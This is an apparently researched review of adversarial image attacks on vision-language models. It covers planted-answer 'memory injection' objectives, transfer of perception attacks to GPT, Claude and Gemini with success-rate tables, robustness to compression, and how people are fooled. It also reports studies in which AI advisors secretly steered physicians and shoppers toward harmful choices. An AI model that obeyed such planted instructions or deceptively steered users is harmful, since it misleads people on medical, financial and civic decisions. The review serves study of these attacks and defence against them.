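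Both studies report making models hallucinate, with success rates close to 100%. Their tests all concern what the picture shows, though "hallucinate" can suggest false claims about the world. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked whether an object was present in a photograph that clearly contained it, and the altered version made the models say no in at least 98.97% of cases at 4/255. In the 2026 study, the target was the sentence "No, there is nothing in the image". *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a paper from August 2026, attacks only the vision encoder and also aims to produce wrong descriptions of the picture.

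 The attacker in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* also needs full access to that encoder.

Wang and colleagues give a few examples of false claims about the world in their 2025 paper. Given a picture altered at 16/255, LLaVA said that Vint Cerf invented the World Wide Web, when it was Tim Berners-Lee. It also said that the skyscraper that opened on Fifth Avenue in 1931 was One World Trade Center, when it was the Empire State Building. It repeated both mistakes when the researchers reworded the questions. When asked who won the 2024 American presidential election, it said Joe Biden.

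The election example is the weakest. LLaVA dates from 2023, so it could not have learned the result, and it might well have named Biden without any attack. The table lists only the answers to the altered picture, so the model might also have given the other false answers without an attack, though this is less likely. The six questions, on three subjects, suggest that an altered picture can produce a short false answer about the world at a smaller budget than the Eiffel Tower example needed, but without a success rate they don't show how often this happens.

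### Advice that appears later in the conversation

The best recent evidence on whether an image can affect answers about things it doesn't show comes from *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026). A picture usually stays in a model's input for the whole conversation, so it can still affect an answer many questions later. In the paper's scenario, a user finds a photograph of a landmark online and asks an assistant where it is. The assistant answers correctly and behaves normally until the user asks which stock to buy, and then it recommends GameStop.

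The search has to reward normal behaviour as well as the planted answer. It looks for the picture x that makes

log p(a | q, x) + log p(t | h, s, x)

as large as possible. The first part is the log-probability of a normal answer a to an opening question q. The second is the log-probability of the planted answer t when the user asks the trigger question s after an earlier conversation h. Without the first part, the model might give the planted answer to everything. The researchers also varied the length of h, so that the attack wouldn't depend on when the user reached the subject.

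The researchers tested three open models with pixel changes limited to 8/255. The four planted answers were the stock tip and recommendations for a phone, a car called the Apple iCar and a vote for the "National Freedom Party". An attempt counted as a success only if the planted answer appeared at the right moment and in none of the earlier replies. The attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, though the search for the image had used conversations of at most eight exchanges. It also worked when the questions were reworded.

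Most of these answers are advice, which can be bad without being false. But Apple doesn't sell an iCar, so a model that recommends one falsely implies that it exists. This is the closest thing to a false fact about the world that researchers have measured at a budget this small. It is still one prepared sentence in answer to one expected question. The researchers only checked answers for the car's name, and didn't test whether the model would invent a price or a dealer if asked. The Eiffel Tower experiment aimed to make the model answer such follow-up questions, but that ability had almost disappeared at 8/255.

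### What this means for the three views

Instruction attacks are more worrying than other attacks that use altered images because they can affect a model's answers about subjects the picture doesn't show. But there is weaker evidence that they are a practical danger. The attackers in these studies had full access to the model, and Bailey and colleagues' images failed on models other than those used to make them. The people at risk are therefore mainly those who use products built on open models. There are many such products, and their users often can't tell which model they are talking to.

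The sceptics can point out that text can make a model state falsehoods more easily than a picture can. The written instruction about Rome worked on all 20 questions, and no picture matched it. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) reports that misleading text cut the performance of 11 vision-language models by an average of 48.2% after a single round of persuasion, even though the picture contradicted the text. But that text was part of the conversation, which an attacker doesn't normally control. A picture's main advantage over text is that it can carry an instruction into a private chat without the user typing anything.

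Attackers may not need to alter an image or write anything false, either. *VisualMontage* (2026) studies how someone can lead a model to a false conclusion by choosing and ordering authentic images, paired with posts that are each accurate. This also complicates the third view, because every photograph in such a sequence could carry a valid signature from the camera that took it.

Some safeguards around the model also look weaker against an instruction attack. Asking the assistant to describe the picture first can expose a perception attack, but it would have helped little with the picture of the armed men, because LLaVA made the claim about the Taliban in its description. A rule against judging strangers' photographs wouldn't apply to a question about shares.

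Other safeguards look stronger. Schlarmann and Hein's attack depends on the picture staying in the model's input, so an assistant could remove the picture before answering unrelated questions. Looking up the Eiffel Tower would also turn up plenty of pages that place it in Paris, although a model given the false instruction might discount them. A slant is harder to check this way, since no page gives the correct mood of a stock chart.

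Removing the picture from the conversation may not be enough if the assistant has a long-term memory. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that store pictures as embeddings and retrieve them later. Even if the written record of an event is accurate, the altered picture's embedding can cause the agent to retrieve that memory in answer to the wrong question, and so to misremember what happened. These false memories are about the user's own past rather than the world, but they would be just as hard for the user to trace to a picture shared weeks before.

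## Do altered images work on the commercial models people use?

Attackers can't inspect ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so they have to develop altered images on models they can inspect and rely on those images also working on the commercial ones. Whether they do depends mostly on the kind of attack. Instruction attacks, which could plant false claims on any subject, have rarely worked on models other than those used to develop them. Perception attacks, which make a model respond as if it had been given a different picture, often work on commercial models, and the methods have improved quickly since 2025.

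### Instruction attacks rarely transfer

Bailey and colleagues tried to make their image hijacks transfer to other models by searching for them on two open models at once. The success rate was 0% on a model left out of the search. The Cornell Tech group's altered images changed the tone of answers from three open models but barely affected GPT-4o's answers.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, reported in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their team, which included Bailey and Emmons from the *Image Hijacks* group, searched for images that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests. Both jailbreaking a model this way and making it state falsehoods require the image to steer the language part of the model like a hidden instruction.

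In tests on more than 40 open models, an image made against one model always worked on that model and almost never on any other, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image made against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none of the others.

An image made against one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. In one experiment, the researchers built four models from identical starting parts and gave three of them extra training data. An image made against the fourth raised the other three's scores for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image made against eight close relatives of a model together usually worked almost as well on that model as on the eight. This is a risk for companies that build a product by training an open model a little further, because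 an attacker can download the original and perhaps other offshoots. The method is little use against GPT or Claude, because their close relatives are private too.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, and their results are now more than two years old.

### Why the two kinds of attack differ

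Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failures by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to the numbers inside it. Two models can respond to inputs identically but arrange their internal numbers differently. An altered input that deceives one will then also deceive the other, because each model converts the input into its own arrangement. A change made directly to the internal numbers deceives both only if they share the same arrangement.

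The mathematical version is short. Suppose a model turns an input x into an internal list of numbers φ(x), then multiplies that list by weights w to get its output, w·φ(x). A second model stores the same information in a rearranged list, Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights, Qᵀw, exactly undo the rearrangement. The two models give the same output for every input, so a change to the input affects both equally. But a change δ to the internal list shifts the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by

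w·(Qδ),

which may be quite different. If Q is a random rotation, the change pushes the second model in the wrong direction half the time. The strongest attack of a given size keeps, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, where H is the length of the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, a common length in small language models, that is about 1.2%. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so this calculation illustrates the idea and doesn't predict any real transfer rate.

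Their experiments fit the idea. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Pixel changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others too, but changes to the numbers in its deeper layers did not. Similarly, text jailbreaks transferred between many vision-language models, but jailbreaks made of raw internal numbers transferred only between variants of the same model.

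Gupta and colleagues count image jailbreaks as internal changes, even though pixels are input in the ordinary sense, because they argue that the language part's real input is text. A picture reaches the language part through an adapter, which converts the vision encoder's output into the kind of numbers the language part uses. Each model learns its own adapter. When the researchers compared open models just after this step, no two represented the same test pictures in a similar way. When they bypassed the adapter and searched directly for numbers to feed to the language part, the jailbreaks did transfer between models.

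An earlier result from Schaeffer and colleagues supports this account. They compared two models with the same encoder, the same language model and the same starting adapter. In one, the adapter and the language model were trained together from the beginning, while in the other, the adapter was trained alone for a while first. This difference in training was enough to stop the attack from transferring at all, even when they optimized the image against eight closely related models at once.

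But perception attacks also pass through the adapter, and they do transfer. Taken literally, the theory would predict that they fail as well. The likely answer lies in what the search aims for. Write g for the encoder, A and B for two models' adapters, x for the altered picture and t for the target picture. A perception attack makes g(x) close to g(t). It follows that

A(g(x)) ≈ A(g(t)) and B(g(x)) ≈ B(g(t)),

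because each adapter has learned to handle ordinary pictures like t, whatever form it converts them into. An instruction attack looks for an x that makes A(g(x)) work as a command in one particular model. Nothing in the search controls what B(g(x)) will do in another.

This account still depends on different encoders representing pictures similarly, since commercial models may not use a public encoder. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich think the representations are similar enough. In their most striking example, they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a computer-generated picture of a woman beside a copy they had altered to match a man, and Claude described two people of different genders.

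Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another reason for their failures: a picture gives the search too much freedom. A short text attack has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, but a picture of the size they used has about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so a search can easily find one that works only on the models it was run on. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because perception attacks have enormous freedom too. The adapter can't be the whole explanation either, because Javier Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between models that process pictures and text together without a separate adapter.

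Neither research team compared the two kinds of attack directly by running both on the same models with the same budget. Gupta and colleagues also mention evidence that large models' internal representations are becoming more alike. If that continues, instruction attacks may transfer better.

### How perception attacks improved

Early perception attacks did badly on commercial models. The 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues, which had worked on open models, succeeded at most once in 100 attempts on each of six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when a later group retested it. That retest is in Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model.)

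The turning point was M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues published in 2025. In the paper's title, they claimed a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Several groups have since built on it, including Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

These later studies use the same test. The researchers pair 1,000 photographs at random with 1,000 others and alter each photograph in the first set to match its partner, the target. They ask the commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target separately. Jia and colleagues used the request "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words". GPT-4o reads the two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 normally counts as a success. The perturbation budget is 16/255,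 twice what the ETH Zurich group used for most of its tests.

Because the 1,000 pairs are random, they give a fair estimate of how often an attack works on pictures in general, unlike the ETH Zurich group's hand-picked pictures.

Jia and colleagues retested the main methods on six commercial models, using the same photographs, budget and public encoders for every method in this table.

| Method | Year | Average of six models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
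|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2025 | 34.8% | 21.9% | 53.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 2025 | 39.7% | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 2026 | 53.7% | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | 58.9% | 39.0% | 72.4% |
| Jia and colleagues' method | 2026 | 75.0% | 67.2% | 82.2% |

M-Attack's success rate is far below the 90% in its title. Newer models may be harder to fool, but the tests also differ in their details, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models have improved.

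The figures for older methods look reliable because a separate group, Yuan and colleagues, got nearly the same ones. On GPT-5.4, they measured 23.4% for M-Attack and 37.9% for M-Attack-v2. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, their figures for these methods differed from those of Jia's group by less than half a percentage point. But no other group has tested the newer method from Jia's group, and that group did not compare it with Yuan's method, FRA-Attack. In the two papers' separate results, the newer method is well ahead of FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4 (67.2% against 44.5%) but barely ahead on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.4% against 72.9%).

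In August 2026 Jia and colleagues also tried their images on five more recent models. The images succeeded 55.7%, 61.4% and 59.6% of the time on three variants of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average is 66.7% across the five models, or about 72% if each company counts equally.

Newer models weren't consistently harder to fool. The average success rate of attacks on GPT models fell by about ten percentage points between the two earlier models and the GPT-5.6 variants, and the rate for Claude Opus fell by seven points between versions 4.8 and 5. Gemini Flash became slightly easier to fool. None of these studies tested a GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable model. The results for earlier models give no reason to assume that these newer ones are immune, but they don't show how often attacks on them would succeed.

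### Matching the parts as well as the whole

Much of the improvement comes from changing what the search tries to match. A vision encoder divides a picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square, plus one list that summarises the whole picture. Older attacks mainly matched the summary. Many different pictures can have similar summaries, so a search can score well by exploiting an oddity of one encoder without adding much that other models would recognise.

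If the target is a dog on a beach, matching the parts as well as the whole requires some regions of the altered picture to resemble the dog's head and others the sand. The match then depends less on the oddities of a single encoder. Matching the parts also suits the design of many vision-language models. In LLaVA, for example, the language part receives the numbers for the squares, not the summary.

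The parts of two unrelated photographs don't correspond neatly, so Jia and colleagues group similar squares, match the groups that fit best and give less weight to groups without a good match. In a smaller test with 100 image pairs, removing this matching cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%. Yuan and colleagues instead match parts by concentrating on what varies from square to square. Removing that step cut their success rates by only three to six percentage points.

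The 85.5% also shows how small tests can mislead. On the full 1,000 pairs, the method averaged 75.0% on the same six models. The researchers had used 100 pairs to choose the method's settings, which may have raised its score on those pairs.

### What counts as success

GPT-4o's scoring instructions are to focus on the main subject and ignore fine details, so a description can pass without closely matching the target. Yuan and colleagues reported their results at four thresholds, so the effect of the threshold is unusually clear.

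| Similarity needed for success | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 (the usual threshold) | 44.5% | 50.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 32.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Every row uses the same images and answers. Someone could truthfully report either that the attack works on GPT-5.4 three quarters of the time or that it almost never does.

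To see what the thresholds mean, suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a fountain so that a model will describe it like a photograph of a dog on a beach. The model describes the dog photograph as "a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee on a sandy beach" and the altered photograph as "a dog standing on wet stone beside a fountain". The guide assigns 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, so this answer might score 0.6. It would pass the usual threshold but fail at 0.9. The model wrongly reports a dog, but it leaves out the beach and the frisbee and still mentions the fountain.

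The strict threshold probably understates how well the attack works. A model that describes the same unaltered picture twice will vary its wording and details, and some of those pairs of descriptions would surely score below 0.9 too. Neither group reports how many, so it is unclear how close 12.1% is to the best possible score.

There is better evidence that a threshold of 0.5 isn't too lenient. The four oldest methods Yuan and colleagues tested almost never changed a commercial model's answer, and they passed at 0.5 in at most 1% of attempts, so two unrelated descriptions seldom reach 0.5 by accident. The exception was the open model Gemma 3, on which the same methods passed 9% to 16% of the time. Some of its answers passed even at 0.9, which suggests that Gemma sometimes gave similar answers to quite different pictures.

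The researchers also extracted up to three main nouns from each target description and looked for them in the model's answer about the altered picture. At least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's answers and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but all of them appeared in only 20% and 28%, respectively. The attack therefore usually gets part of the target scene into the answer, but much less often all of it.

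### Does a matching description amount to a harmful falsehood?

The test measures how often an attacker can replace what the model takes to be the main subject of an image. Such errors usually do little harm. If the model reports a dog in a photo of a fountain, a person looking at the photo can see that there is no dog, and little depends on the answer anyway. To cause harm, an attacker needs a particular error, such as the wrong name for a medicine.

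Similarity scores are poor at detecting those errors. In a harmful attack, the original and target pictures often show similar things, such as two kinds of mushroom. If a model described an altered death cap as "a cluster of wild mushrooms", its answer could be true and still score well against a description of oyster mushrooms. Conversely, an answer that dangerously calls the death cap an oyster mushroom can score badly if it gets the rest of the target picture wrong.

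The identity test by Zhang and colleagues is much smaller, with 90 swapped faces, but it is better evidence about harmful falsehoods because it counted a specific false statement that a user might act on. The larger tests show that transfer doesn't depend on a few images that happened to work.

A request for a description is also among the easiest questions to attack, because it gives the model none of the hints about the truth that a question about the text in a picture can give. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only descriptions, and they leave more specific questions and longer conversations to future work.

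### How large the change has to be

Fooling commercial models takes much larger image changes than fooling open ones. With full access to an open model, researchers have forced exact captions with changes of 1/255 and fixed sentences with changes of 4/255. In the ETH Zurich identity test, the share of answers naming the chosen person was close to zero on all four models at 4/255. It reached 22% to 54% at 8/255 and rose substantially again at 16/255.

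Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with descriptions. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their success rate was 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. Jia's group used a budget of 16/255 to get the 66.7% average on the five newest models. If the newer method's success rate fell as much at 8/255 as Yuan's did, it would be around 30%, but Jia's group doesn't report a test at that budget.

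Small changes can still be enough for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues showed six models pictures of a Samsung watch and an Apple Watch, and all six recommended the Apple Watch. After the researchers altered the Apple Watch picture at 4/255 to match a toy watch made of candy, most of the models switched to the Samsung, though one caption in the paper says all of them did. A smaller change was probably enough because the attack only had to make one product look worse, whereas in the identity test the model had to give a particular name. This single example doesn't show how often such a small change would work.

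The similarity between the original photograph and its target seems to matter less than one might expect. Jia and colleagues measured it with CLIP, and on the commercial models it averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones. But they paired the images at random, so few pairs would have been as alike as two faces or two watches.

### Compression, screenshots and resizing

Images on the internet usually change before they reach a chatbot, because platforms compress them and users crop or screenshot them. If these changes destroyed the attacker's alteration, the attack would work much less well in practice than in these tests.

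Ordinary compression does little to stop altered pictures from working. Yuan and colleagues processed 100 altered pictures in three ways before showing them to the models. The row without processing comes from a separate run of the same method.

| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 55% | 82% |
| JPEG compression | 48% | 55% | 80% |
| Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest | 59% | 63% | 83% |
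| Slight blur | 3% | 22% | 29% |

The higher rates after cropping may be partly due to chance, since there were only 100 pictures per model. The effect of blur is too large to be due to chance. Blurring averages away the fine differences between neighbouring pixels that the alteration depends on.

Jia and colleagues got similar results for compression, which lowered their average on 100 pairs from 85.5% to 80.3%. The average was 77.8% after reducing each colour to 16 brightness levels, 60.5% after a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and 58.7% after processing by DISCO, a neural network trained to clean adversarial images. Their alterations therefore survived smoothing better than Yuan's survived blur, though the filters were different. The attackers in these tests hadn't planned for the processing, so the results are weak evidence of how well a filter would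 work once attackers knew about it.

There is little evidence on whether altered images still work as screenshots. Zhang and colleagues say that a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, but they give no success rates and don't make the same claim about chatbots. Their closest evidence for chatbots is a demonstration with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. They gave it a screenshot of Amazon's search results for smart watches, in which they had replaced one product's photograph with an altered picture of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. Their pufferfish picture also seemed to work after they posted it on X, so it presumably survived any processing X applies to uploads.

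None of these studies measured the effect of added random noise, or of resizing on its own. Zhang and colleagues say only that their images still work after common kinds of degradation. The lack of a resizing test matters more. Both large studies used photographs 224 pixels on each side, the input size of the public CLIP encoders. A phone photograph is many times larger, and a platform or assistant may shrink it before it reaches the model. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels much as blurring does, so the success rates for small pictures may not hold for large ones.

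## Do people notice the alteration or doubt the answer?

Even if an altered picture fools ChatGPT or Grok, the person who asked about it may notice the alteration or doubt the answer. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich define a successful attack as one in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants and a person who sees the picture and the conversation finds nothing unusual in them. But their success rates cover only the model's answer. Evidence about whether people notice the alteration or doubt the answer has to come from other research, most of which did not involve altered pictures.

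### How visible the changes are

Zhang and colleagues concede that their attacks are "not fully imperceptible". Even when the changes are limited to 4/255 or 8/255, the search tends to leave traces a person can make out, especially in a high-resolution picture. The researchers suspect the traces partly explain why the images work on models they weren't made for. If so, an attacker may not be able to remove the traces without weakening the attack. But the researchers did nothing to hide the changes beyond limiting their size, and they expect a more careful attacker could make them harder to see.

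They also argue that an attack can succeed even if some people spot it, depending on where it happens. Under a post on X, one reader who recognises the traces can warn everyone else. In a private chat, only the victim could notice, and they have no particular reason to look.

The perturbation budget is a poor guide to visibility, because it limits each pixel separately but people see patterns. With a limit of 8/255, an attacker could make every pixel in a photograph of a gravel beach under a clear sky eight levels brighter, and hardly anyone would notice without the original beside it. Changes of the same size scattered over the gravel would disappear among the stones. But the same limit would also let the attacker make the outline of a face eight levels brighter than the sky around it, which many people would see.

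In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) needed a fair comparison for their altered photographs, so they flipped the pattern of changes from left to right and added it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern changed the pixels by the same amounts, but the changes no longer lined up with what the photograph showed. A control experiment found that the unflipped pattern still distorted the picture more noticeably.

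### Alterations can nudge people too

Veerabadran and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the patterns that fool neural networks also influence people. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people looked at two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. In the most telling experiment, the photograph showed neither of the things it was altered towards. Participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat.

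People would have picked the cat version half the time if the patterns had no effect on them. Averaged over maximum pixel changes from 2/255 to 16/255, they picked the version the networks favoured about 55% to 57% of the time. At 2/255, they picked it 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

The alterations do affect people, but very slightly. When the researchers asked what a single altered picture showed, people made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255. The effect was somewhat larger at 32/255, the size of change Zhang and colleagues needed for their medicine boxes. Veerabadran's group asked people to tell cats from dogs at that level, with no time limit, and participants got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of pictures with the pattern flipped. Someone who looks at an altered photograph of the moon landing will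 almost certainly still see the moon landing.

The researchers worry that someone could use such small effects on a large population, for instance to make a politician look more trustworthy. They didn't test this, and it is very different from making an omelette look slightly more like a cat. For the deception of chatbots, the finding matters mainly because it shows that a pattern can influence people without their noticing it. They can lean slightly towards "cat" and still take the pattern for noise.

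Participants also found alterations more convincing when the researchers made them with self-attention networks, which relate every part of a picture to every other part. Those alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. Many public versions of CLIP are also self-attention networks, so the traces in the ETH Zurich images may have more structure than random speckle.

A user who notices the traces still has to work out what they mean. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often guess how a machine will label an altered picture. Many of their pictures were conspicuously altered, including handwritten digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were making educated guesses based on features such as colour and the short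 list of answers offered. When they controlled for this, agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance. If they are right, someone who notices odd speckle on a mushroom photograph will have little idea that a model would identify it as a different mushroom.

### When the wording gives the attack away

The answer may be a better clue to the attack than the picture. Grok's long answer about the altered Tylenol image revealed the attack by naming Roaccutane, but Grok left out the name when asked for a single sentence.

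Several of the other ETH Zurich examples also use questions that give the model no chance to say something that would expose the attack. For instance, a shopper comparing watches tells the model to "just say left, middle, or right". People do ask questions like these, but the wording makes the attack harder to notice.

Who writes the question therefore affects whether people notice the error. On X, the attacker can post the picture with a question that asks for a short answer, and other people then read the reply. In a private chat, the user writes the question. A pregnant woman who asks an open-ended question about a medicine is more likely to see the wrong name than someone who reads a one-line reply under a post.

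This clue exists only if the target is something with a name. The target for the historical photographs was only the phrase "fake news", and ChatGPT answered that the moon landing picture looked altered or synthetic. Someone who had asked whether the picture was real would see nothing odd in that answer.

A careful user might look for the evidence behind an answer, but Grok often gives little. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers to verification requests named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Most of those requests concerned written claims, but the answers show what users are accustomed to. An unsourced false verdict on a photograph would look much like Grok's other replies.

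Asking a second chatbot is also of limited help, because an altered picture can mislead several models in the same way. Renault, Mosleh and Rand report in *@Grok Is This True?* that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so a user who asked both would sometimes discover that one was wrong. But a woman who checked a false answer about Roaccutane with another of the models in the ETH Zurich test would most likely have got the same answer.

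### How seriously people ask

Counts of fact-check requests on X leave out some of the questions that attackers can exploit with altered pictures. Bobek and colleagues classify "Who is in this picture?" as a request for information rather than verification. Requests for information made up 36.6% of all prompts to Grok, about twice the share for verification. Most of them probably had nothing to do with identifying people, but the ETH Zurich identity attack depends on someone asking who is in a picture.

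On the other hand, many people who ask Grok to check something don't want to know the answer. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort the requests and classed 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok under a post to mock its author. They have already made up their minds, so a false answer would give them something to use against the author without changing what they believe.

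Others were probably just trying out a new feature. In Bobek's sample, 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once. The sample ended less than three months after Grok arrived on X, so it can't show how many of them later came to rely on Grok.

In September 2026, Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 American adults what share of the claims Grok checks it rates as true. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, and the actual figure was 51.4% of the posts that received a clear verdict. The public evidently doesn't expect Grok to always agree or always debunk, which gives its verdicts some value as information. But the question was about which verdicts people expect from Grok, and someone can predict those accurately without trusting it.

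### Whether AI verdicts change beliefs

The most relevant experiments are those in which the AI's verdict was wrong. In an early one, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines with their pictures, half of them true and half false. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict on each headline and knew that it came from ChatGPT.

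When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw no fact-check (plausible range about 7 to 19). When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, the share who believed it was about 9 points higher (plausible range 2 to 16). Both results rest on very few headlines, since ChatGPT called only four true headlines false and was unsure about only two false ones.

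Rejecting a true headline resembles calling the moon landing fake, but in the death cap case Grok endorsed something false. ChatGPT never did that in this experiment. It judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false and hesitated over the other two. The study therefore can't show how far people follow a confident false endorsement, which is the more dangerous error when the subject is a medicine or a mushroom.

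ChatGPT 3.5 could not look anything up, and people may respond differently to today's models, which search the web and cite what they find. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a chatbot running on GPT 5.1 with 705 Americans. The chatbot searched the web while answering, gave its verdict first and usually cited at least three sources. Participants rated how much they trusted each headline, questioned the chatbot about it at least once, and rated it again.

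The chatbot's correct verdicts moved people's trust in headlines in the right direction, but its wrong and inconclusive verdicts also changed that trust significantly. The researchers had made the chatbot lean left or right by restricting its sources and telling it which outlook to adopt. People who disagreed with its politics were no less willing to lose trust in a false headline. An attacker may therefore not need a chatbot that shares the user's politics.

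Other experiments suggest that AI persuasion can make people's beliefs either more or less accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), personalised replies from an AI moved people's ratings of true and false statements towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points, compared with 0.1 in the control group. He and colleagues cite preliminary work from 2026 by Costello and colleagues, who found that AI models could increase belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they could reduce it.

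However, knowing which AI gave an answer can affect how people respond to it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People who dislike Grok's owner or regard Grok as partisan may be much less likely to trust a false answer from it.

Most of these headlines concerned events that participants could not have witnessed and might never have heard of. People have much firmer views about the moon landing, so a single "fake" verdict would probably shift those views by less than 12.75 points. A stranger's photograph of a mushroom is more like an unfamiliar headline, so the effect could well be larger there.

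### Whether experts catch misleading advice

An experiment published in October 2026 offers discouraging evidence on whether expert knowledge helps people recognise false advice. For *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries and similar emergencies. The physicians worked through anonymised cases from their own field with help from an AI. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to steer them towards the correct options in some cases and towards harmful ones in others. A panel of experts had decided beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

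| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decisions. Experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

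Ordinary users do no better with everyday choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people asked AI advisors about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, sometimes a nonexistent product in the shopping cases. These advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight.

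Most people thought the misleading advisors were helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8% said this about one misleading version and 78.9% about another, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. A few people may have sensed that something was wrong, but far too few for a company to see a clear problem in its user ratings.

Both experiments probably overstate what an altered picture could do. The AI had the correct facts of the case and was deliberately arguing against the right answer, so it could choose its arguments and respond to objections. A model that has misread a picture isn't trying to persuade anyone. If a doctor objects, it can only keep describing what it received, and each new detail could reveal the mistake. But the physicians had advantages that most users lack, including years of training and full case notes to check the advice against.

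Two smaller medical studies are closer to the case of altered images, because the errors were already in the advice and nobody was using the conversation to pursue a goal. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

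Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses worse, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation. The students were beginners, so the result may reflect how novices learn more than how people in general use AI.

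### Whether warnings help

The simplest warning, telling people that an answer came from an AI, seems to do little. DeVerna's participants knew that ChatGPT had checked the headlines, and its mistakes still influenced them. Bobek and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chae and Tewksbury, which likewise found that knowing AI was involved did not make a fact-check less persuasive.

Training may do more, but there is little evidence. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. Even if the course helped, very few chatbot users will take 20 hours of training.

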